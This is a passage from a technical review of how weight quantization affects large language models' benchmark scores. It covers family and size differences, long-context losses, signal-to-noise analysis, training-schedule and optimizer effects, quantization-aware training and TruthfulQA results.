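| 0.6B | 70.8% | 30.6% | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| 1.7B | 80.7% | 44.2% | 70.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
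| 4B | 95.4% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 2.5% |
| 8B | 95.9% | 81.2% | 89.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 2.2% |
| 14B | 98.1% | 87.9% | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 8.4% |

At 4 bits, the smallest models already lose a fifth or more of their score, while the larger ones lose 5% or less. At 2 bits, where the study tested only GPTQ, every model scores close to chance regardless of size.

Oberländer, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *GRINQH*, provide a check on a second family. Their paper proposes a new method that reads some weights at higher precision than others as the model runs. To have something to compare it with, they ran the standard methods on seven Llama and Qwen3 models in one set-up, with groups of 128 weights. Their MMLU scores were:

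| Model | BF16 | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | RTN, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.9 | 33.7 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.6 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4 | 66.7 | 56.4 | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 71.6 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.0 | 45.2 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 | 60.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
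| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 49.1 |

Retention somewhat exaggerates the effect of size. Qwen3-0.6B is only 15 points above guessing at full precision, so each accuracy point it loses lowers its retention by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-0.6B also loses more accuracy points at 4 bits, 6.2 against 1.3, and at 3 bits it does no better than guessing.

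A model family's accuracy loss at one size is a poor guide to its loss at other sizes. Qwen3 lost less than Llama at 8 billion weights, but among smaller models with 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.8 points while the larger Qwen3-1.7B lost 4.2.

Someone short of memory can choose between a larger model at 3 bits and a smaller one at 4. In these results, the better choice depends on the model sizes. Qwen3-4B with 4-bit GPTQ needs about 2 GB for its weights and scored 66.7 on MMLU and 79.2 on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B with 3-bit GPTQ needs about 3 GB and scored lower on both, at 64.3 and 67.8. The 3B and 8B Llama models show the same pattern. Between smaller neighbouring sizes, however, the larger model at 3 bits scored higher on MMLU. For example, Qwen3-4B at 3 bits scored 56.4, against 51.4 for Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits, although the smaller model was still ahead on GSM8K, 61.3 to 46.2.

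The 3-bit losses here are much larger than the 1.5 points that Kurt measured on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B in llama.cpp's Q3_K_M format. Much of the difference is probably because Q3_K_M, despite its name, uses well over 3 bits per weight. Kurt's 3.7 GiB file works out at almost 4, while 3-bit weights in groups of 128 take about 3.1.

### Llama and Qwen on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured a much wider gap between the two families in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. They used MMLU to measure how much general ability their models lost to quantization. With 3-bit AWQ, their Llama model fell from 63.1 to 42.6, and their Qwen model only from 79.7 to 74.6. After correction for guessing, Llama kept 46% of its score and Qwen 91%.

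However, the two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, differ in size. Zhou and colleagues' results with the same method and bit-width indicate roughly how much this matters. Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B raised retention on the knowledge tests by 6 points. Oberländer and colleagues' results give the gap between families at equal size. With 3-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept 59% of its MMLU score above guessing and Qwen3-8B kept 77%. Together, a family difference of 17 points and a size difference of 6 would explain only about half of the 45-point gap.

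Some of the rest may come from how Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the test. The models wrote out their choices, so a change in wording can move a model's score. Their Llama result rose by 2.8 points when they quantized its weights and activations to 8 bits with SmoothQuant, and by 1.7 points with 4-bit AWQ. Both gains were statistically significant, even though rounding can't add factual knowledge to a model.

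The same study includes two models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, one built on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 14B. With 3-bit AWQ, the Llama-based one lost 9.7 points, less than half as much as the ordinary Llama model, although it has the same architecture and number of weights. The Qwen-based one lost 2.5 points. A loss can therefore depend on a model's training as well as its design, though the extra reasoning may also have reduced the loss.

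At 4 bits, differences between the families are easier to see on harder tests. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, studied whether models can tell that they have been quantized. To measure how much ability the models had lost, they ran MMLU-Pro and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) with no solved examples and the models' reasoning mode off. The table gives the 16-bit scores and the changes at 4 bits, with weights quantized in groups of 128.

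| Model | MMLU-Pro, 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ | RTN | BBH, 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ | RTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 | 42.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 | 48.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −4.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 | 58.1 | −1.0 | −22.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 | 46.3 | −2.2 | +1.0 | −3.9 |

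Llama-3.1-8B lost about 3 to 4 points more than Qwen3-8B on both tests with every method. On MMLU-Pro, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. On plain MMLU, the two models lost similar amounts with 4-bit GPTQ, 2.0 and 1.3 points.

The larger models produced two failures that have little to do with bit-width. Google's Gemma-3-27B lost 25.5 points on MMLU-Pro with 4-bit AWQ, but it also lost 18.8 with 8-bit AWQ and only 0.2 with 8-bit round-to-nearest. Damage from rounding should have almost disappeared at 8 bits. Izawa and colleagues conclude that AWQ and Gemma 3 are incompatible, and a fault in the rescaling step would be consistent with that. Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 points on MMLU-Pro with 4-bit round-to-nearest but only 3.9 on BBH, which looks more like a failure on one test than a general loss of ability. Averaging the results makes such failures hard to see. The 4-bit Gemma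 models lost an average of 11 points across the three methods, which would make Gemma seem fragile, yet with GPTQ it lost less than Llama-3.1-8B.

### Long inputs

MMLU questions are short, and some quantized models fail only when the input is long. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3.1 and three Qwen2.5 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In one benchmark, RULER, the model has to find a value hidden in a long English passage. OneRULER has a similar task in 26 languages and includes passages with nothing to find.

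At 8,000 tokens all the quantized models did about as well on RULER as the originals. The losses appeared at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, mostly in 4-bit models. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the part of the computation that tracks each token's position, but they did not test this.

The most extreme difference between families came with NF4. Averaged over the two longer context lengths, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on OneRULER, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. NF4 needs no calibration data, and the software quantized both models with the same procedure at load time, so a difference in procedure can't explain the gap. Such differences could contribute to the gaps in the study's AWQ and GPTQ results, because most of those models came already quantized from different publishers.

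Qwen models can also lose many points on long inputs, so the result doesn't show that they generally cope better. On RULER, NF4 lowered the score of Llama-3.1 8B by 30.7 points, Qwen2.5 7B by 29.7 and Qwen2.5 32B by 15.7. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5 72B lost 10.3. Larger models aren't always safer either. On OneRULER, NF4 was the best of the quantized formats for Llama-3.1 8B but by far the worst for the 70B model.

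Part of the 70B model's problem may be that it declines to answer more often when quantized. When the team asked it for short biographies, the share of responses with no checkable claim rose from 29% at full precision to 52% with NF4. A model that declines more often would also miss values it could have found.

Llama-3.1 70B has also had problems at 8 bits. Lee and colleagues' 8-bit GPTQ version scored below their 4-bit one, which rounding error could not explain. Mekala and colleagues also found that the default GPTQ recipe for 8-bit weights reduced this model's accuracy, which they restored by adding SmoothQuant. Because two teams had trouble with the same model and method, something unusual in the model's weights is a more likely explanation than a mistake in one team's run.

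### Signal and noise inside the model

To find out why losses differ so much, Zhou and colleagues compared the values inside each quantized model with those in the original. They treated the original values as signal and the change caused by rounding as noise, so a high signal-to-noise ratio means that rounding changed the values little relative to their size.

Their analysis starts with the error that a single layer adds. Let $w$ be the weights that produce one of the layer's outputs, $\delta$ the change that rounding makes to them, and $\Sigma$ the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs $x$ from some task, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. In decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of ten, the ratio splits into three terms:

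$$\mathrm{SNR} = M + S - N$$

$$M = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert \delta\rVert^2}, \qquad S = 10\log_{10}\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}, \qquad N = 10\log_{10}\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\delta}{\lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

$M$ compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding error. $S$ measures how strongly the task's inputs excite the weights, and $N$ measures how strongly the same inputs excite the error.

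Suppose an output depends on two weights, both equal to 1, and on two unrelated inputs, one with nine times the energy of the other. Rounding shifts one of the weights by 0.1. Whichever weight shifts, $M$ is 23 dB and $S$ is −3 dB. If the shifted weight multiplies the weak input, $N$ is −10 dB and the ratio is 30 dB. If it multiplies the strong input, $N$ is about −0.5 dB and the ratio is 20.5 dB. The same rounding error therefore adds nine times as much error energy to the output when it affects the weight on the strong input.

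Lowering the bit-width mainly reduces $M$. The choice of method affects both $M$ and $N$. At 3 bits, SpQR does well on both and round-to-nearest does badly on both, while AWQ has a good $M$ but loses some of the benefit because its $N$ is high. The choice of task changes the other two terms but not $M$, since the weights are the same. Of the three tasks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mainly because its inputs line up more closely with the error, which is consistent with the large losses on reasoning. They did not run the analysis on a knowledge test, so it does not explain the losses on MMLU and TriviaQA.

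Each layer also passes on the errors it receives from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues describe this with the inverse ratio, noise to signal:

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

$R_l$ is the error that reaches layer $l$, $Q_l$ is the error the layer adds, and $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks $R_l$. Small differences in $G$ compound across layers. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01, the final error is 0.16 when $G$ is 0.95 and 0.66 when $G$ is 1.05.

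In the 3-bit Qwen3 models, inherited error soon outweighed newly added error. The two smallest models magnified the inherited error through much of their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. Larger models also tended to add less error at each layer. These two effects could plausibly explain why small models fail first. The formula closely reproduced the measured error, but Zhou and colleagues took $G$ and $Q$ from the same runs, so the match shows only that the terms they left out are small, not that the formula could predict a new model's loss.

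To test whether the ratio tracks accuracy, they compared pairs of quantized models that differed in one respect, leaving out pairs whose retention differed by less than a point. They counted how often the model with the higher ratio also had the higher retention, which would happen half the time by chance.

| What differs | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | 177 | 98.3% |
| Method | 189 | 86.8% to 89.4% |
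| Size, using typical channels | not given | 87.7% to 89.2% |
| Size, using total energy | not given | 47.7% |

The figure for bit-width is the least informative, because almost any measure of damage would rank an 8-bit model above a 2-bit one. The agreement on methods is better evidence, since those pairs have the same nominal precision. For size, the result depends on how the ratios inside a model are combined into one number. The median across layers of a typical channel's ratio works well, but the ratio of total signal to total noise does no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues preferred the typical-channel version after seeing these results, so it still needs testing on other models.

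A model with a higher ratio usually keeps more of its score. The rates measure only agreement on order, so they don't show how much more it keeps or whether raising the ratio would raise the score.

None of the pairs compares one family with another, so the agreement rates don't test whether the ratio is lower in Llama-3-8B than in Mistral-7B, though it may well be. Even a lower ratio wouldn't explain why Llama-3-8B's weights are harder to round, because the two models differ in both training and architecture, and this study didn't vary either separately.

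## How training changes the loss: SmolLM3 and models trained for low precision

At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B came last among the five families that Zhou and colleagues compared, and their results could not explain why. One possible cause is the amount of text Meta trained it on, about 2,000 tokens per weight, which is a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Two papers from November 2024 argued that models lose more to quantization the longer they train. Later experiments indicate that much of this effect comes from the learning rate at the end of training rather than from its length.

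### The 2024 hypothesis

Both papers measured the damage by validation loss, the logarithm of a model's perplexity on text it did not train on. A rise of 0.1 means perplexity is about 10% higher.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized them with GPTQ. One formula closely fitted the rise in validation loss:

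$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $P$ the number of bits per weight. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The exponents on $D$ and $N$ were close, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. More training also improves the full-precision model, but by less and less. At the highest ratios of tokens to weights, the damage grew faster than the improvement, so further training made the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the weights hold more information as training continues, which makes rounding errors more harmful.

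The other paper, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Its researchers took 20 snapshots of each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and quantized them with GPTQ to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They fitted a slightly different formula:

$$\delta = \frac{0.017\,D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

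On the paper's curve, doubling the training text raises the damage by 44%, and doubling the model's size lowers it by 15%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by almost five. The paper extended the curve to models trained on 100 trillion tokens and predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits.

These constants transfer poorly to other models. For 8 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens, roughly Llama-3-8B, the formula gives a rise of 0.41 at 4 bits. Kurt's 4-bit perplexities for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, correspond to a rise of only 0.03 to 0.06. Kurt's formats use slightly more than 4 bits per weight, but even at 4.5 bits the formula gives 0.22. The paper fitted Llama and Qwen models separately, and the formula's general shape may well hold for them too, but a forecast for 100 trillion tokens also needs the right constants.

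### SmolLM3 and other open training runs

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the weights can settle. Under a cosine schedule it falls gradually through most of the run, so a model that has seen more text also has a lower learning rate. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, which lets researchers separate the effect of more text from the effect of a lower learning rate.

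In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of snapshots from six open training projects to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the percentage increase in validation loss.

Their clearest case is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its quantization error climbed early in training, then stayed roughly constant through about 11 trillion tokens at a fixed learning rate. The Pythia formula, by contrast, predicts that the damage would more than triple between 1 trillion and 11 trillion tokens. When the learning rate came down, the error rose sharply to its highest level of the run, while the full-precision model kept improving. By then SmolLM3 had seen about 3,700 tokens per weight, nearly twice as many as Llama-3-8B.

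Open-sci, a smaller model trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed the same pattern. In the four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, the error grew slowly under a cosine learning-rate schedule and then jumped during a short, steep final decay. Amber's 4-bit error rose after a brief disturbance in training, and Apertus had large, erratic errors from the start, possibly because of a numerical fault. In both models, the error still increased as the learning rate fell.

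Later training changed the error again. At 3 bits, the error fell when SmolLM3 was trained to handle longer inputs, rose after training on reasoning, and fell after instruction and preference training. The released model is a weighted average of two of these versions and had less error than either. The same was true of the averaged OLMo 2 models. A base model may therefore lose a different amount of accuracy at 4 bits than the chat model built on it.

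Quantization also reduced SmolLM3's accuracy on benchmarks, including MMLU, more as the learning rate fell. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues divided the lost accuracy by the full-precision model's error rate, so a fall from 80% to 78% counts as 10%, and a fall from 60% to 58% counts as 5%. This makes better models look more fragile, so the rise in validation loss is stronger evidence.

### Controlled experiments

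Finished training projects differ in many ways besides the learning rate, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own 160-million-weight model on up to 100 billion tokens. They held the learning rate constant in the main run and started branches from it at five points between 12 and 82 billion tokens. In each branch, they lowered the rate to zero. The branches ended with similar quantization errors, although some had seen several times as much text as others. Tests with AWQ and LLM.int8() showed similar trends.

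They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. The damage grew with the amount of training text under the original cosine schedule. Under warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and not at all in a 160-million-weight one. They raise a similar objection to the Pythia study, whose snapshots came from partway through training runs.

Several changes to training reduced the damage:

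- Higher learning rates helped. Models trained at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar validation losses at full precision, but the one with the higher rate did better at 3 and 4 bits. A test on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 architecture gave the same pattern.
- Averaging five successive snapshots from a run with a constant rate gave a worse full-precision model than lowering the rate. At 3 bits, the averaged model matched or beat the others.
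- Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, but less than a higher learning rate.

The proposed explanation concerns the curvature of the loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the standard approximation for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights of a trained model:

$$\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

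$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the weight change. In a narrow valley, $\kappa$ is large, so a small rounding error raises the loss a lot. A high learning rate keeps the model out of narrow valleys because the training steps are too long to stay inside them. Lowering the rate lets the model settle into one.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature rose when the learning rate fell. They also found that quantization moved models trained at higher rates further from their original weights but raised their loss less, because a smaller $\kappa$ more than offset the larger $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, likewise found that a lower learning rate late in pretraining made models sharper, and that sharper models forgot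 more when fine-tuned on something new.

Watts and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training for low curvature. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, measures the slope there, and uses it to update the original weights. In a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, the method cut the rise in loss at 4 bits from 0.14 to 0.08. They then used it for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training. At full precision, the resulting model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks than the model trained without the method, 42.9 against 43.2, but its score fell 40% less when it was quantized to NF4.

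These experiments also support part of the 2024 hypothesis. Watts and colleagues trained their 60-million-weight models on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight. With the usual optimizer, the damage from 4-bit quantization grew considerably with the amount of training text, even when they lowered the learning rate only at the end. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage stayed flat at 160 million weights, but their longest run had only about 625 tokens per weight, so this result may not hold for much longer training.

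Training length therefore matters in at least some small models, but token count alone is a poor guide to a model's quantization loss. The 2024 formulas leave out the learning rate, which can change the loss substantially even when the data and model size stay the same. Llama-3-8B's large loss could come from its long training, its learning rate or something else. Meta released only the model's finished weights, so outsiders can't repeat the SmolLM3 analysis on Llama-3-8B.

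### Optimizers and outliers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights. AdamW is the usual choice, and newer ones such as Muon often train better full-precision models. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and stopped all models of the same size at the same validation loss. They then quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits with round-to-nearest. The table shows average accuracy on three commonsense and science tests for two of the sizes. They trained the largest models with only three of the optimizers.

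| Optimizer | 760 million weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| AdamW | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Scion | 53.7 | not trained |
| PSGD | 52.1 | not trained |
| Muon | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| SOAP | 46.2 | not trained |

The models had similar accuracy before quantization, so the gaps are mostly due to rounding. Predicting the losses from outliers would have given nearly the opposite order, because Shampoo produced the most extreme activations relative to the median and Muon the least. Higher learning rates also made outliers larger with every optimizer, although Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher rates made weight quantization less harmful.

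Like Zhou and colleagues, who studied 3-bit Qwen3 models, Vlassis and colleagues found that most of the error at each layer came from earlier layers. Outliers help to predict how much error a layer adds, but not how much later layers will magnify it. Models trained with Muon magnified error most in their linear layers. The total relative error at the end of the network tracked accuracy much better than outliers did.

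Shampoo's advantage is less certain than Muon's weakness. Shampoo led AdamW by less than half a point at two of the four larger sizes, and its 500-million-weight model had the highest loss of the six after quantization, despite scoring best on the tests. Muon's weakness may not extend to weight-only quantization. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), Muon and its variants gave the lowest perplexity after 4-bit quantization of small language models, and methods based on plain gradient descent degraded most. Rounding the activations may have caused much of Muon's collapse in the earlier study, though the two studies also used different models and compared Muon with different optimizers.

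### Quantization-aware training

Developers can also include rounding in training, which matters most below 4 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the post-training methods that round each weight separately fell to near-random accuracy at 2 bits. A method that trained the quantized model on the same data avoided this drop.

Maskey and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which repeats four steps:

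1. The software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight and rounds it to get the weight the model will use.
2. It runs the model on training text with the rounded weights, so the measured loss includes the damage from rounding.
3. It calculates how the loss would change if each rounded weight moved slightly. Rounding is a staircase, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the true slope would give no useful signal. The software skips the rounding in this calculation and passes the slope straight to the high-precision copy.
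4. It updates the high-precision copy and starts again.

Suppose a copy has the value 0.11, the nearest permitted values are 0.08 and 0.18, and each update adds 0.008. After two updates the copy is at 0.126 and the model still uses 0.08. The third takes it to 0.134, past the midpoint, and the model switches to 0.18. If that raises the loss, later updates can push the copy back or adjust other weights to compensate. When training ends, the developer needs to publish only the rounded weights.

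Training with 4-bit weights and activations largely removed Muon's problem in Vlassis and colleagues' experiments. Their 1.5-billion-weight Muon model scored 67.1 when trained this way, 2.1 points below its full-precision counterpart. The AdamW model lost 1.1 points and the Shampoo model 0.8. The training runs also used a better rounding scheme than the earlier test, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

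Quantization-aware training doesn't remove the effect of training length either. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that with 4-bit weights and activations, the gap in loss between quantized and 16-bit models grew with the amount of training data. The learning-rate schedule seems less of a concern. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) found that the same schedule worked best at every bit-width tested, including 16, 8 and 6 bits, although all the models were very small.

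Many developers apply the method to a finished model, ideally using its original training data. This is harder for models that have gone through reinforcement learning, in which they write answers and learn from the scores. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains that the software would have to quantize the model both while it writes and while it learns. The paper instead investigates distillation, which trains the quantized model to imitate the full-precision one.

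### Larger models in the same memory

If training can make low-bit weights work, a developer can use the saved memory for more weights. Maskey and colleagues tested this with three models that each need about 7.8 GB. They trained all three on 150 billion tokens and then on instructions, using quantization-aware training for the 4-bit and 1-bit models. These two models used values fitted to the distribution of the weights instead of evenly spaced values.

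| Test | 4B weights, 16-bit | 12B weights, 4-bit | 31B weights, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval, instruction version | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |

The 4-bit model is clearly better than the 16-bit one, especially on MMLU and GSM8K. The case for going down to 1 bit is weaker. The 1-bit model leads on all three coding tests, but none of the table's gaps between it and the 4-bit model reaches two standard errors.

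A formula that Kumar and colleagues introduced gives a similar picture. It treats a low-precision model as equivalent to a smaller full-precision one, with an effective number of weights

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right).$$

Maskey and colleagues fit $\gamma$ as 3.32 for their format. The low-bit models use 4.25 and 1.25 bits per weight, including the scales, so the three effective sizes are about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion. Most of the gain comes from moving to 4 bits.

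Although the models use equal memory, the 31-billion-weight model takes nearly eight times as much computation to train on the same text as the 4-billion-weight one. The 150 billion training tokens amount to less than 5 per weight for the largest model, far below current practice. If the damage grows with training data at 1 bit as it does at 4, longer training could reduce or reverse the 1-bit model's lead. The 1-bit model was also slower, generating 61 tokens a second against 79 for the 4-bit model and 89 for the 16-bit one.

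### When there is no full-precision version

The comparison shows which model to choose for a given amount of memory, but it doesn't measure quantization loss. Measuring that would require a 16-bit counterpart to the 12-billion-weight model, which Maskey and colleagues didn't train.

The same problem arises with models that developers release at low precision. Maskey and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as a frontier model that uses quantized weights, and describe a recent trend towards 4-bit integer formats. When such a model has no full-precision version, several substitutes could be used for comparison, and each comparison measures something different.

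Converting the published 4-bit weights to 16 bits doesn't change their values, so comparing the two versions shows no loss. The high-precision copy from training is a better reference if the developer has kept it. But training adjusted that copy to work well after rounding, so without rounding it may do worse than an ordinary 16-bit model would. If the developer started from a finished 16-bit model, that model is a natural reference, but the difference in scores then includes the effects of the extra training. That training could raise a score enough to hide a loss from rounding, or lower it for reasons unrelated to rounding.

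The cleanest reference is a second model trained the same way but without rounding, which Vlassis and colleagues used. This is affordable at 1.5 billion weights. For a frontier model it would mean paying for much of the training twice, and outsiders usually lack the data and recipe. For example, *QUASAR* (2026) reports that Google has released quantization-aware checkpoints made with an unpublished 4-bit recipe. Some of the files were then converted further for llama.cpp.

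Bonsai-27B shows how much the extra training can change a model. Prism ML made it by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to use 1-bit weights. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compared the two models' files and found that only a small fraction of Bonsai's 1-bit weights matched what direct rounding would have produced. Even the parts that Prism ML left at full precision had changed.

Ferrara tested both models, along with ordinary quantized versions of Qwen, by asking them to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At 2.27 bits per weight, an ordinary version merely repeated the opening in 53% of its answers. Bonsai did so in at most 6%, despite using only 1.13 bits. However, it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype 28 percentage points less often than full-precision Qwen. Rounding and retraining happened together, so the comparison can't show which caused the change, and Ferrara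 reports Bonsai separately from the quantized versions of Qwen.

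## TruthfulQA scores of 4-bit and 2-bit models

The measured effect of quantization on TruthfulQA scores depends on which version of the test a study uses. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues ran several versions on the same quantized models. One 2-bit model of Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 7 points on multiple choice, but the share of its written answers that counted as true barely changed, and its combined score for truth and informativeness rose by more than half.

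### True and false statements

Fu and colleagues also ran a simpler test, asking seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion weights to label statements true or false. Some statements were about plain facts, such as which country a city is in. Others negated a fact, joined two with "and", or offered two alternatives with "or". The last set, CommonClaim, covers common knowledge and includes vague or disputed statements. Guessing would score about 50%.

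The 4-bit models used GPTQ or AWQ, and most came already quantized from various publishers. The 2-bit models used AQLM, which replaces each group of eight weights with entries from learned tables called codebooks. The 1x16 variant uses one entry from a large codebook, and the 2x8 variant adds entries from two small ones. In models marked PV, the publisher trained the quantized weights further, so a change in these models' scores can come from rounding or from training, as with Bonsai-27B.

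| Model | Version | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Or" | CommonClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| | AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| | AQLM-PV 2x8, 2 bits | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
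| | AWQ, 4 bits | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16-bit | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| | AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

Most 4-bit models scored within a few points of the original. The main exception was the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on "and" statements. GPTQ at the same bit-width lost nothing on those statements, so the loss probably comes from that AWQ file or recipe.

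At 2 bits, the 2x8 variant of the 8B model fell to chance accuracy on negated statements, while the 1x16 variant lost only about a point. The paper's text reverses the two variants, attributing the collapse to 1x16 and recommending 2x8 as the remedy. The 70B model lost at most 6 points on any type of statement at 2 bits.

### Multiple choice against written answers

For TruthfulQA, Fu and colleagues gave the models six worked examples and had GPT-4o judge whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The last column is the product of the percentage of true answers and the percentage of informative answers.

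| Model | Version | MC1 | MC2 | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 38.6 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 27.5 | 16.5 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 36.5 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 23.3 | 13.9 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.3 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 23.7 | 14.1 |
| | AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits | 31.9 | 51.7 | 59.7 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| | AQLM-PV 2x8, 2 bits | 30.6 | 49.5 | 56.2 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16-bit | 33.5 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 39.0 |
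| | AWQ, 4 bits | 33.0 | 51.2 | 64.7 | 55.3 | 35.8 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 30.9 | 48.7 | 64.4 | 52.8 | 34.0 |

At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost just over 2 points on MC1, not much more than one standard error. It lost about as much on MC2, close to the 1.7 points that Kurtić and colleagues measured. At 2 bits, the 1x16 model lost 6.7 points on MC1 and the 2x8 model lost 8.0. These losses are probably real, because they are about three standard errors of the difference between two independent scores. Guessing earns 20% to 25% on MC1. After correction for guessing, the 1x16 model kept 51% to 64% of its MC1 score and the 2x8 model kept 41% to 57%.

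The results differ for written answers, where the share of true answers fell by less than a point in three of the four quantized Llama-3.1-8B models. Llama-2-13B with AWQ shows the opposite pattern, losing 0.5 points on MC1 and 3.2 on written answers. Neither version of the test is consistently more sensitive to quantization.

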